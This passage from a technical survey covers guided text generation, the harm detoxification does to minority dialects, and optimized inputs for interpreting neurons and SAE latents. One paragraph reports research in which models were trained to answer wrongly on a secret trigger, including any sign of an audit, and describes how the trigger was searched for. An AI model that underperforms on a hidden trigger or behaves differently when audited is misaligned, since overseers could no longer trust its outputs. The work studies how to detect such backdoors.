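where g is the guidance strength. At g = 0 the language model writes as usual. At g = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the program then writes what the language model would have written anyway, minus the texts that lack the attribute. Above 1, the formula exaggerates the classifier's preferences. As g grows without limit, only the text with the highest c among those that p allows remains.

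The table applies the formula to three possible continuations of a text, with made-up values for p and c.

| Continuation | p | c | Share at g = 1 | Share at g = 10 | Share at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.900 | 0.5 | 83.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Fitting | 0.099 | 0.9 | 16.5% | 94.9% | 34.9% |
| Garbled | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 65.1% |

A strength of 10 gives almost exactly what a user would want. At 50, the program usually writes the garbled text, although the classifier prefers it only slightly to the fitting one. The garbled text overtakes the fitting one when g exceeds

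log(p_fitting / p_garbled) / log(c_garbled / c_fitting)

which is 44 in this example. If the garbled text were a million times less probable, the threshold would rise only to 176, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. The language model therefore delays the arrival of unnatural text but doesn't change which text the classifier scores highest. Only a probability of exactly zero keeps a text out at every strength.

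The threshold also depends on the classifier's scale. If the fitting text had a c of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold would be about 508, because c can't exceed 1 and the garbled text could score only slightly higher. A reward model's score r has no such limit. Replacing log c with r turns the formula into p · e^(g·r), which is also the ideal outcome of RLHF with a penalty for drift, so overoptimization in training involves the same trade-off.

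### Where the classifier acts

No program can score every possible text, so practical methods apply the classifier while the language model is writing. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, a program that applies a small classifier to the hidden states, the numbers that a language model has computed for the text so far and uses to predict the next token. Before each new token, PPLM changes these numbers in 3 to 10 small gradient steps so that the classifier gives the desired attribute a higher probability. Larger steps steer the text more strongly toward that attribute.

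Dathathri and colleagues warn that these steps alone would quickly produce "fooling examples". To guard against this, their program also penalizes changes to the language model's predictions, and it mixes the altered predictions with the original ones, which get a weight of 0.05 to 0.2.

PPLM is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, leave the hidden states alone and multiply the probability of each candidate for the next token by c^ω, where ω plays the role of g. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each of the tens of thousands of candidates. GeDi instead uses a small language model, trained on labeled reviews, that can predict the next token of either a positive or a negative review. If both kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

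c(text) = p(text | positive) / (p(text | positive) + p(text | negative))

Two runs of the small model are enough to compute c for every candidate. The formula also cancels out what the two kinds of review have in common. "Cinematic" is likely in both, so the formula doesn't favor it, and the program can write cheerful text about something other than films. Guiding a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi and 3.1 seconds with PPLM.

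Unfinished text is hard to classify because "The food was not" can end in praise or in a complaint. For *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) therefore trained classifiers on the beginnings of texts to predict whether the finished text would have a desired attribute. In one test, the steered model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". It wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth and last syllable.

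FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely candidate tokens and keeps the strength g at 1. Yang and Klein note that a higher strength would be easy to apply but would depart from Bayes' rule. With a perfect classifier and no limit on candidates, adjusting one token at a time at g = 1 gives exactly the right probabilities for whole texts, while other strengths generally do not.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replace the classifier with two further language models, one trained on text with the attribute (p₊) and one on text without it (p₋):

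new probability ∝ p(token) · (p₊(token) / p₋(token))^α

If a token has a probability of 0.02 in the first model and 0.005 in the second, the ratio is 4, and a strength α of 2 multiplies the token's weight by 16. For a whole text, the ratio is proportional to the odds c / (1 − c), which keep growing as c approaches 1, so DExperts has no upper limit like the one on c^g. To guard against junk tokens, it first keeps only the most likely tokens, which together hold 90 percent of the probability, and sets the rest to zero. The discarded tokens can't appear at any strength, but a series of individually likely tokens can still make a bad text.

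### Repetition and fluency at higher strengths

Dathathri and colleagues had GPT-2 continue "The potato" at nine steering strengths. The target was the probability that the next token is on a list of science words, which they used instead of a trained classifier.

| Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | An encyclopedia-style entry on nutrients, which places the potato in the carrot family |
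| 0.01 | Researchers find that potatoes grown on genetically engineered wheat are toxic |
| 0.04 | Scientists alter the potato's "electron spin resonance" |
| 0.05 | A sentence about a laboratory experiment, then "experiment" over and over |
| 0.1 | "The potato, which scientists at the lab", then only "experiment" |

The text grew more scientific and less sensible before it collapsed into repetition. Repetition satisfies this target because it rewards only listed words. Chance also affects when the text collapses. At a strength of 0.03, the continuation in this series was readable, but two others ended in endless repetitions of "experiment" and "science". Turning the guidance off after 20 tokens prevented this.

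Dathathri and colleagues steered sentiment with a trained classifier and asked people to judge the results. They also tested best-of-n, in which the classifier chose among ten texts.

| Method | Right sentiment (human judges) | Perplexity | Fluency (human judges, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of ten | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Guided | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
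| Guided, best of ten | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

Picking the best of ten ordinary texts worked about as well as guidance, without reducing fluency. Guidance by itself made the text noticeably worse to read but didn't raise its perplexity. Repetition may explain this, because a word that has just appeared several times is easy to predict.

Perplexity can also underrate good writing. In Yang and Klein's couplet test, guidance raised the share of lines with the right metre, rhyme and ending from zero to 44 percent, while perplexity rose from 44 to 71. But Shakespeare's lines had a perplexity of 334, and only 45 percent of them passed the automatic check.

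Liu and colleagues compared how well the methods make continuations positive. They used prompts that GPT-2 continues positively about half the time and prompts that it always continues negatively. The last column measures variety, and a low value means more repetition.

| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences, relative to length |
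|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no guidance | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 | 0.79 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 | 0.83 |

PPLM's high average perplexity comes from a few texts that went badly wrong. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues varied the steering strength from −3.4 (negative sentiment) to 3.4 (positive sentiment). Fluency declined smoothly in both directions, and they settled on 3.2 because further increases reduced fluency more and changed sentiment less.

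Steered text can stay fluent but lose its original content. When Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". At a steering strength of −4, a sentence about cats playing with yarn became one about cats playing with "rotten cereal".

### Guidance in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from noise or a row of blanks and refines the whole text over many steps, so guidance can affect every position at once. *TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) guided such a model with a reward model. During refinement, each position holds a blend of tokens, as in the Gumbel-softmax method. At every step, the program feeds the blends to the reward model, calculates the gradient of the score, multiplies it by a guidance weight, and adds the result to the language model's predictions.

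A weight of 0.25 raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, by 3 points. Much higher weights produced texts made up mostly of dashes, which still earned a high reward. Unlike the repeated "experiment", the dashes are unrelated to what the reward model is supposed to measure, which makes them closer to the gibberish that direct searches find. Tae and colleagues also found that too many refinement steps made the text more repetitive while lowering its perplexity.

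Other diffusion models fill in blanks with whole tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives two kinds of guidance for them. One is the formula above, applied at every step. The other, classifier-free guidance, needs only a single network, which has learned to write both with and without an instruction:

log p_guided = log p(text | instruction) + w · [log p(text | instruction) − log p(text)]

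By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals log p(instruction | text) plus a constant. The network therefore contains an implied classifier, and w is the extra weight on it.

In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested this method with the diffusion model LLaDA on 13 tasks with checkable requirements, such as using certain words. Moderate guidance could improve fluency, but stronger guidance could reduce it. In every task, guidance lowered the success rate on some prompts.

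Under the formula, the average of log c can only rise or stay level as g increases, so such a drop in success means that either the implied classifier differs from the real requirement or the program no longer follows the formula. The second explanation has some mathematical support. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves, for simple distributions, that the approximations in most reward-guided diffusion programs cause over-optimization by themselves. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) identifies a flaw in earlier guidance methods for discrete tokens and proposes a correction. Some of the bad text at high strengths may therefore come from the sampling method rather than the classifier.

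Guidance also seems to matter most early in generation. For prompts that benefited from it, Zhou and colleagues could often switch it off while much of the text was still blank. Timing the switch-off separately for each prompt kept success within a preset margin of full guidance on all 13 tasks. In every task, the model handled some prompts without any guidance.

Programs can learn when to apply more or less guidance, but the trade-off with fluency remains. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that learned schedules turned positive texts negative at least 99.4 percent of the time, but negative texts positive only 35 to 40 percent. The harder direction needed stronger guidance. Liu and colleagues had also found it easier to steer toward negative text, and suspect that a positive text is easier to turn negative than the reverse.

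Text from recent models thus still degenerates when steering is too strong. Strong guidance has a similar effect in image models, filling pictures with saturated colour until the object disappears (*Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, 2026). *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports an apparent exception, in which stronger intervention in a model that describes images barely changed perplexity. The test covered a limited range of strengths, so the output could still collapse beyond that range.

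For models that write from left to right, the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) distinguishes methods that apply a reward model at every token from those that apply it after each longer segment. Scoring longer segments takes less computation and avoids misleading scores. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a reward model may give a low score to a good answer merely because the answer stops mid-word. Computation is also a problem in diffusion models, so *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) calculates the reward gradient once and reuses it for several tokens, which makes guided generation up to 4.4 times faster at similar quality.

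### Detoxified language models

Steering a model away from toxic language works well by automatic measures. Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 write 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. For 52 percent of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic according to the moderation service Perspective API. GeDi reduced this share to 22 percent and DExperts to 13 percent. Human judges also found DExperts' text less toxic than plain GPT-2's, and equally fluent. However, results vary with the language model. In tests reported in *UniDetox* (2025), DExperts did poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on Falcon and LLaMA 2.

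In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) lowered the automatic toxicity score as far as they could. They removed toxic documents from the training data, guided the model with PPLM, and used a separate classifier to choose among up to four outputs. Together, the three methods reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 44 to 1 percent, and the share of toxic prompts that did so from 87 to 8 percent.

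Human judges agreed that the methods made the text less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they considered most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 percent of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Selection can produce this pattern even if the scoring service never changes. Suppose 80 of 100 high-scoring texts are toxic and 20 are harmless. If detoxification removes 76 of the toxic texts and 10 of the harmless ones, 4 toxic and 10 harmless texts remain, so most of the remaining high scores are errors. Lowering the score further would mainly remove harmless text.

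Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering the training data harmed minority groups, but did not measure this for PPLM. They compared the model's cross-entropy before and after filtering. At first, it predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, but filtering worsened predictions of it the most. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the study's term for the variety closer to that of white Americans.

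Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar effects from guidance itself. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. For GeDi, they compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-aligned English at different guidance strengths. Perplexity on the African-American English versions was about three times as high without guidance and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength.

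Xu and colleagues attribute this to toxicity data in which dialect and identity terms often occur with the toxic label, a correlation that also misleads toxicity classifiers. In the guidance formula, a higher strength g magnifies the effect. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a 0.95 probability of being harmless, but only 0.6 if it contains an identity term. At g = 1, guidance makes the version with the term about a third less likely relative to the version without it. At g = 10 it becomes 100 times less likely, and at g = 30, GeDi's default, about a million times.

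Annotators rated GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than plain GPT-2's in more than 80 percent of their judgments. They preferred GeDi on relevance half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in White-aligned English.

Cross-entropy can miss such losses when a program filters finished texts. Welbl and colleagues prove that such filtering raises cross-entropy by at most

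−(1/n) · log ε

where n is the number of tokens and ε is the lowest probability with which the filter accepts a text. A filter that rejected 99 percent of all 100-token texts about women would raise cross-entropy on them by no more than 0.046.

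## Text that maximizes a single neuron or feature

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text and read the top dataset examples, the passages with the highest activations. If the top ten passages all mention rivers, the neuron presumably has something to do with rivers. One pass through the collection covers thousands of neurons, so each neuron takes little computation, and the passages are real writing that people can easily read. But they can be misleading because they depend on which collection the researchers used.

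### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed several collections of sentences to the same BERT model and read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer.

| Collection | Sentences | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
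| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes a document, card or device out of a bag or pocket |

Each set has a clear theme, but the themes are unrelated. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the result.

To see how common this is, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer. A clear pattern therefore doesn't show that a neuron represents that pattern, or even that the neuron is a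 more natural unit than a random mixture.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences that lie farthest in any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and share a theme. Each of the four collections also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. As a result, the question that lies farthest in a given direction comes from a different region than the farthest sentence taken from a novel. Some of the patterns may also be annotators' mistakes.

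If a neuron encodes a concept, that concept should show up along the whole range of the neuron's activations, not only at the top. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection of text, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only about 6 percent showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. About 3 percent would be expected if the two collections were unrelated, so some trends carry over, but most don't. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that none of the patterns in the collections reflects what a neuron encodes.

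### Optimized phrases in a caption model

Activation maximization doesn't require choosing a collection of texts to search, since the program can put together words that no writer has combined. Poerner and colleagues showed the benefit with Imaginet, the small caption model for which their five-word strings beat the best passages from the captions. One target was the score that the network's language part gives to "race" as the next word. The best caption passage was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.5, which suggests that only horse racing matters. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.3, so motorbike racing matters too, although few captions mention both.

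The optimized strings also gave better evidence than the top passages about whether the network had learned grammar. Captions are mostly grammatical, so the top passages can make the network look sensitive to grammar even if it isn't. For one neuron in the visual part, which predicts what a scene looks like, the top passage was "fighter jet flying in formation" and the best optimized string was "propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight". Optimized strings for this part rarely contained words like "in" or "the". Some strings for the language part had such words just before the predicted word, as in "campbell lawn raincoat under an" for "umbrella". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the language part had learned some grammar, while the visual part responded to content words.

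Readers can check whether a string fits a target such as "umbrella" or "race" because these outputs have a known meaning, but they can't do this for neurons in the middle of a large language model. The blending method that worked for Imaginet also mostly failed on BERT.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which builds on greedy token-swap search. A search for activation alone tends to produce gibberish, so EPO subtracts a penalty for low fluency:

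objective = activation − λ · (average cross-entropy per token)

The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency. The table applies the formula to two strings that the researchers found for one neuron.

| String | Activation | Cross-entropy | Objective at λ = 0.1 | Objective at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
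| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The second string wins at low values of λ and the first at high ones, with a tie at about 0.66.

No single λ suits every neuron. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B. For a neuron in layer 17, the best string with a perplexity below 100 reached 84 percent of the highest activation found. For a neuron in layer 7, the best such string reached only 6 percent, but a string with a perplexity of 112 reached 58 percent.

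EPO therefore optimizes for several values of λ at once, with one string for each. The researchers used eight values, spaced from 0.1 to 10. In each round, the program makes variants of every string by swapping tokens, as GCG does, but it uses the gradient of the whole objective. It then pools all the variants and picks the best for each λ, so a variant of a fluent string can replace a less fluent one, or vice versa. Every 30 rounds, the program keeps only one string and builds a new set from it, which helps it escape local optima. With a single string and a λ of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

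The result is a Pareto frontier, a series of strings that runs from fairly readable to extreme. No other string the search found beats any of them on both activation and fluency. For a neuron in layer 12, the series runs from "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of 57 and an activation of 4.6, to "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of 14,559 and an activation of 6.8. The beginning changes a great deal, but every string contains "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un", so these are probably the tokens that matter.

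### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues examined neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in much more detail. Its activations above 5 come almost entirely from phrases like "for example". Sixty runs of EPO produced several kinds of strings.

| Kind of string | Relevant part | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | "so for example" | 7.3 |
| Spanish | "ejemplo" | 7.6 |
| Misspelling | "For exampl," | 8.1 |
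| Several cues together | "for EX'd example" | 8.9 |
| Highest found | "Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.2 |

Top dataset examples would have revealed the ordinary phrases. The search also found that misspellings such as "exmaple" activate the neuron, which a researcher would have to scan a lot of text to discover. Combining phrases, as in "i.e. for example", activates the neuron more strongly than the usual phrases do, though hardly anyone writes that. The researchers suspect that the model checks for several phrases separately, and that a string containing more than one triggers several checks.

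At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of real text, the optimized strings activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 points more strongly than the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. But not every run found such strings. Among strings with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation was 8.6 in one run and 0 in another.

The strings with the highest activations also leave out the mixed texts that produce activations up to 5, and a stronger search would move further away from those texts. To learn what else the neuron responds to, a researcher has to look at passages from the middle of the activation range. Thompson and colleagues also suggest searching for several strings that differ from each other as much as possible, a method borrowed from work on images.

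Some neurons activate most strongly on a mix of different kinds of text. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responded strongly to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and to "depending". The optimized strings activated it more strongly than any passage in the dataset, where the maximum was 4.6, but the researchers still couldn't work out what it does.

They also ran EPO on random directions, 50 in each of seven layers, and compared the results with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached higher values when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's strings had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6. In this test, then, optimization had an advantage over a large collection of text only when it could produce unusual strings. EPO strongly activated these directions even though training never singled them out, so a high activation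 alone doesn't prove that a direction means anything.

### Searches on sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly because of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. Because an SAE keeps most of its latents inactive on any given text, each latent tends to respond to one thing. Cardoso and colleagues report that an early attempt to use EPO on SAE latents produced moderately interpretable strings.

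Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested several search methods on 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. They picked latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single words or long passages. They also improved EPO in two ways. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o proposes new strings based on the current ones every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random selection of the others, and the diffusion model LLaDA rewrites the rest.

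The table shows how often each method found a string that activated a latent more strongly than its top dataset example did. It includes only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Method | Beats the top dataset example |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given a description of the latent and its top examples | 17.3% |

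A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues put the upper limit for ordinary text at about 400, so many of the winning strings may be far from readable. In a small test, cross-entropy correlated closely with people's ratings of fluency (0.94), but Graham and colleagues point out that the measure also favours generic sentences and repeated words.

Some of the strings showed that earlier ideas about a latent were mistaken. The top examples of one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. For another latent, GPT-4o relied on a misleading published description and wrote text that barely activated it. The searches found that this latent responds mostly to the number "1".

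A search can also meet its target in an unintended way. In another task, EPO had to rewrite one sentence of a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The target was the probability of the word "rash", and EPO produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which raised the probability of the word in its medical sense.

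*ContextBench* also shows that a suitable internal target can make a search much easier. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger, then searched for the trigger by maximizing the probability of wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases and never found a longer one, because a partly correct password does not raise that probability. It also failed when the trigger was any sign that someone was auditing the model. The researchers then trained a detector for this trigger on the model's activations and maximized activation along the detector's direction instead. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases, but training the detector required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor might not have.

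### ADAPT and the choice of starting text

Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison with their own method, ADAPT. They took 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, 486 in all, and varied the same three properties as Graham and colleagues. Latents in later layers usually reach much higher activations, so they divided each string's activation by the latent's highest activation on the dataset. A ratio of 1.2 means that the string activates the latent 20 percent more strongly than any passage in the dataset.

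ADAPT begins with beam search, which builds several groups of likely text. It then improves them over 25 rounds, either using the gradient to swap tokens or drawing replacements from the language model's predictions. Each group keeps its own best strings so variations of a single string don't take over. A fluency penalty increases during the search. ADAPT beat GCG on 70 percent of the latents, EPO on 79 percent and beam search on 84 percent. Its average ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers, whereas GCG became weaker in the later ones.

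EPO also did worse than GCG on most latents. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that EPO tends to fill its population with slight variations of one string, some more fluent and others that activate the latent more strongly. Their version of GCG ran six separate searches and reported the best result, which gave it more chances to avoid a dead end.

Starting a search from text written by a language model also gives a modest advantage over starting from random tokens. On 50 mostly difficult latents, the researchers ran GCG three times from each kind of starting point, and the written text led to a higher activation in 62 percent of the comparisons.

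Part of the problem is that some latents respond to only one token in a vocabulary of 256,000. Until the string contains that token, little more than a noisy gradient guides the search, so a low ratio may only mean that the search didn't find the token.

### Whether the strongest strings make sense

A high ratio shows that a search worked, but the string helps a researcher only if it reveals what the latent responds to. Cardoso and colleagues therefore asked three raters, one of them an author of the study, to score strings from 1 to 5 for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw three strings in random order: one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty (λ = 1) and one from ADAPT. They also saw the latent's top dataset examples and a short explanation by the researchers.

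| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right topic, but no clear pattern |
| 3 | A pattern that is understandable only with the explanation |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the examples |

Plain GCG puts no limit on how strange a string may be, and its results usually mix languages, punctuation and word fragments. Strings with higher activations still tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the strings with higher activations than the top dataset example were interpretable. Among strings with lower activations, the relationship was less clear.

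The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's strings scored significantly higher than the others. In a separate test with penalty weights λ between 0.3 and 9, the search reached lower activations when the penalty was larger. This is evidence against the idea that a penalty helps a search avoid dead ends.

A string can therefore be gibberish and still show clearly what a latent responds to, whereas the gibberish that reward models scored highly had no recognizable connection to a good answer. Cardoso and colleagues had reason to expect this difference, because an attack on a chatbot can succeed through several mechanisms, some of them unrelated to its apparent subject, while a search on a latent targets one specified place in the network.

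The correlation doesn't show that raising the ratio of a given latent's string from 0.8 to 1.2 would make the string clearer. It compares different latents, and a latent that responds to one distinctive word is both easy to activate and easy to recognize. The researchers also added ten of the 60 latents because their ratios were above 1, to get more strings at the high end, and a wider spread of ratios tends to raise a correlation. The raters already had an explanation, so they were judging whether they could recognize a pattern, which is easier than discovering one.

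The finding about fluency is also limited because the raters judged only one penalty, which may have been too weak to change the strings much. Most of the latents came from the later layers, where activations are high. If a latent has an activation of 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 at λ = 1 improves the objective by only 5 points. ADAPT's higher ratings don't resolve this, because ADAPT uses its own penalty.

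All 60 latents come from one model with 2 billion parameters and from a method that favours latents with a single meaning. The result might well differ for a neuron like Thompson's neuron 1000, whose strongest activations have no common theme.

The same search can maximize two latents at once. Simply adding the activations could lead the search to maximize one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues used

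objective = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the two activations. If both are 1, the objective is 1,024. If one is 2 and the other 0, it is only 2. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, the search found a string containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. For Marvel and words like "bit", it found "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits". Some pairs don't work, for instance when each latent requires a different token in the same position.

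### Neurons with one main job

Several studies in 2026 challenged the belief that neurons are too mixed to interpret. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function and about 7 percent had two related ones. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

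Three years earlier, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT result also concerned a different kind of unit, single entries in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. The newer studies look at the hidden units inside each layer, as Thompson and colleagues did.

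If most neurons have one main function, the text that activates a neuron most should usually reveal it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model to zero for each text, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations, which were also the easiest to describe. A neuron's weak activations on varied texts may therefore affect the model's predictions much less than a list of examples suggests.

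Tigges and colleagues also reached very high activations without swapping tokens. AI agents experimented on a neuron and described it, and a language model then wrote text to match the description. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. GPT-4o had rarely managed this in *ContextBench*, but it was targeting SAE latents and had to work from existing descriptions, some of them wrong. With a good description, readable text may activate a neuron as strongly as a researcher needs.

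A neuron with one main function can still respond to very different texts. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A search for the highest activation might find only one of these kinds of text, or combine several in one string, as in "i.e. for example". The number of functions a neuron appears to have also depends on whether one counts weaker activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether it has one function or several depends partly on how one defines a function.

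Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can have a single effect on the output even when its top inputs look unrelated. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A search for the inputs that activate this neuron most strongly could return text about passwords, text about the Bible or a mix of both, and "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of the neuron's inputs.

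Top inputs are still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their top passages and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Other researchers doubt that single neurons explain much. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, the text that maximizes one of them explains little about why a large model makes a particular prediction. The post did not test the 90 percent estimate but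 described plans for a study that would.

A direction can also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary features behave this way.

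For mixed neurons, researchers can look for the separate concepts in the neuron's weights without using any text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start by converting a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a neuron stands for one concept, a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. Kurtosis measures this:

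kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Their program turns the weight vector slightly to raise the kurtosis, while a penalty keeps the vector close to the original. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the process to find the next concept. To check the results, they had a language model write texts matching the description of each concept. For 46 to 71 percent of the concepts, depending on the model and layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than unrelated ones. The best figures for concepts from SAEs were 34 to 49 percent. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's separate concepts won two to three times as often as descriptions based on its top-activating texts.

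## Optimized embeddings that match no word

The searches described so far had to produce real tokens. A program that can feed the model any vector can simply follow the gradient, but the vector it finds usually matches no token, so it can't be read as text.

BERT's 30,522 token embeddings are points scattered through a mostly empty space of 768 dimensions. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), Patel, Wang and colleagues point out that a model receives only token embeddings during training and never learns about the space between them. They expect its behaviour there to be jagged and hard to interpret.

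### The best vector for a single neuron

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues searched this space for the input that most activates each of 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers. Each input was a single vector between the markers that open and close a text. They adjusted the vector over 5,000 gradient steps, with no penalty for differing from the embeddings of real words. For comparison, they also ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT and recorded the one that activated each neuron most.

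| Average over 924 neurons | Optimized vector | Best word |
|---|---|---|
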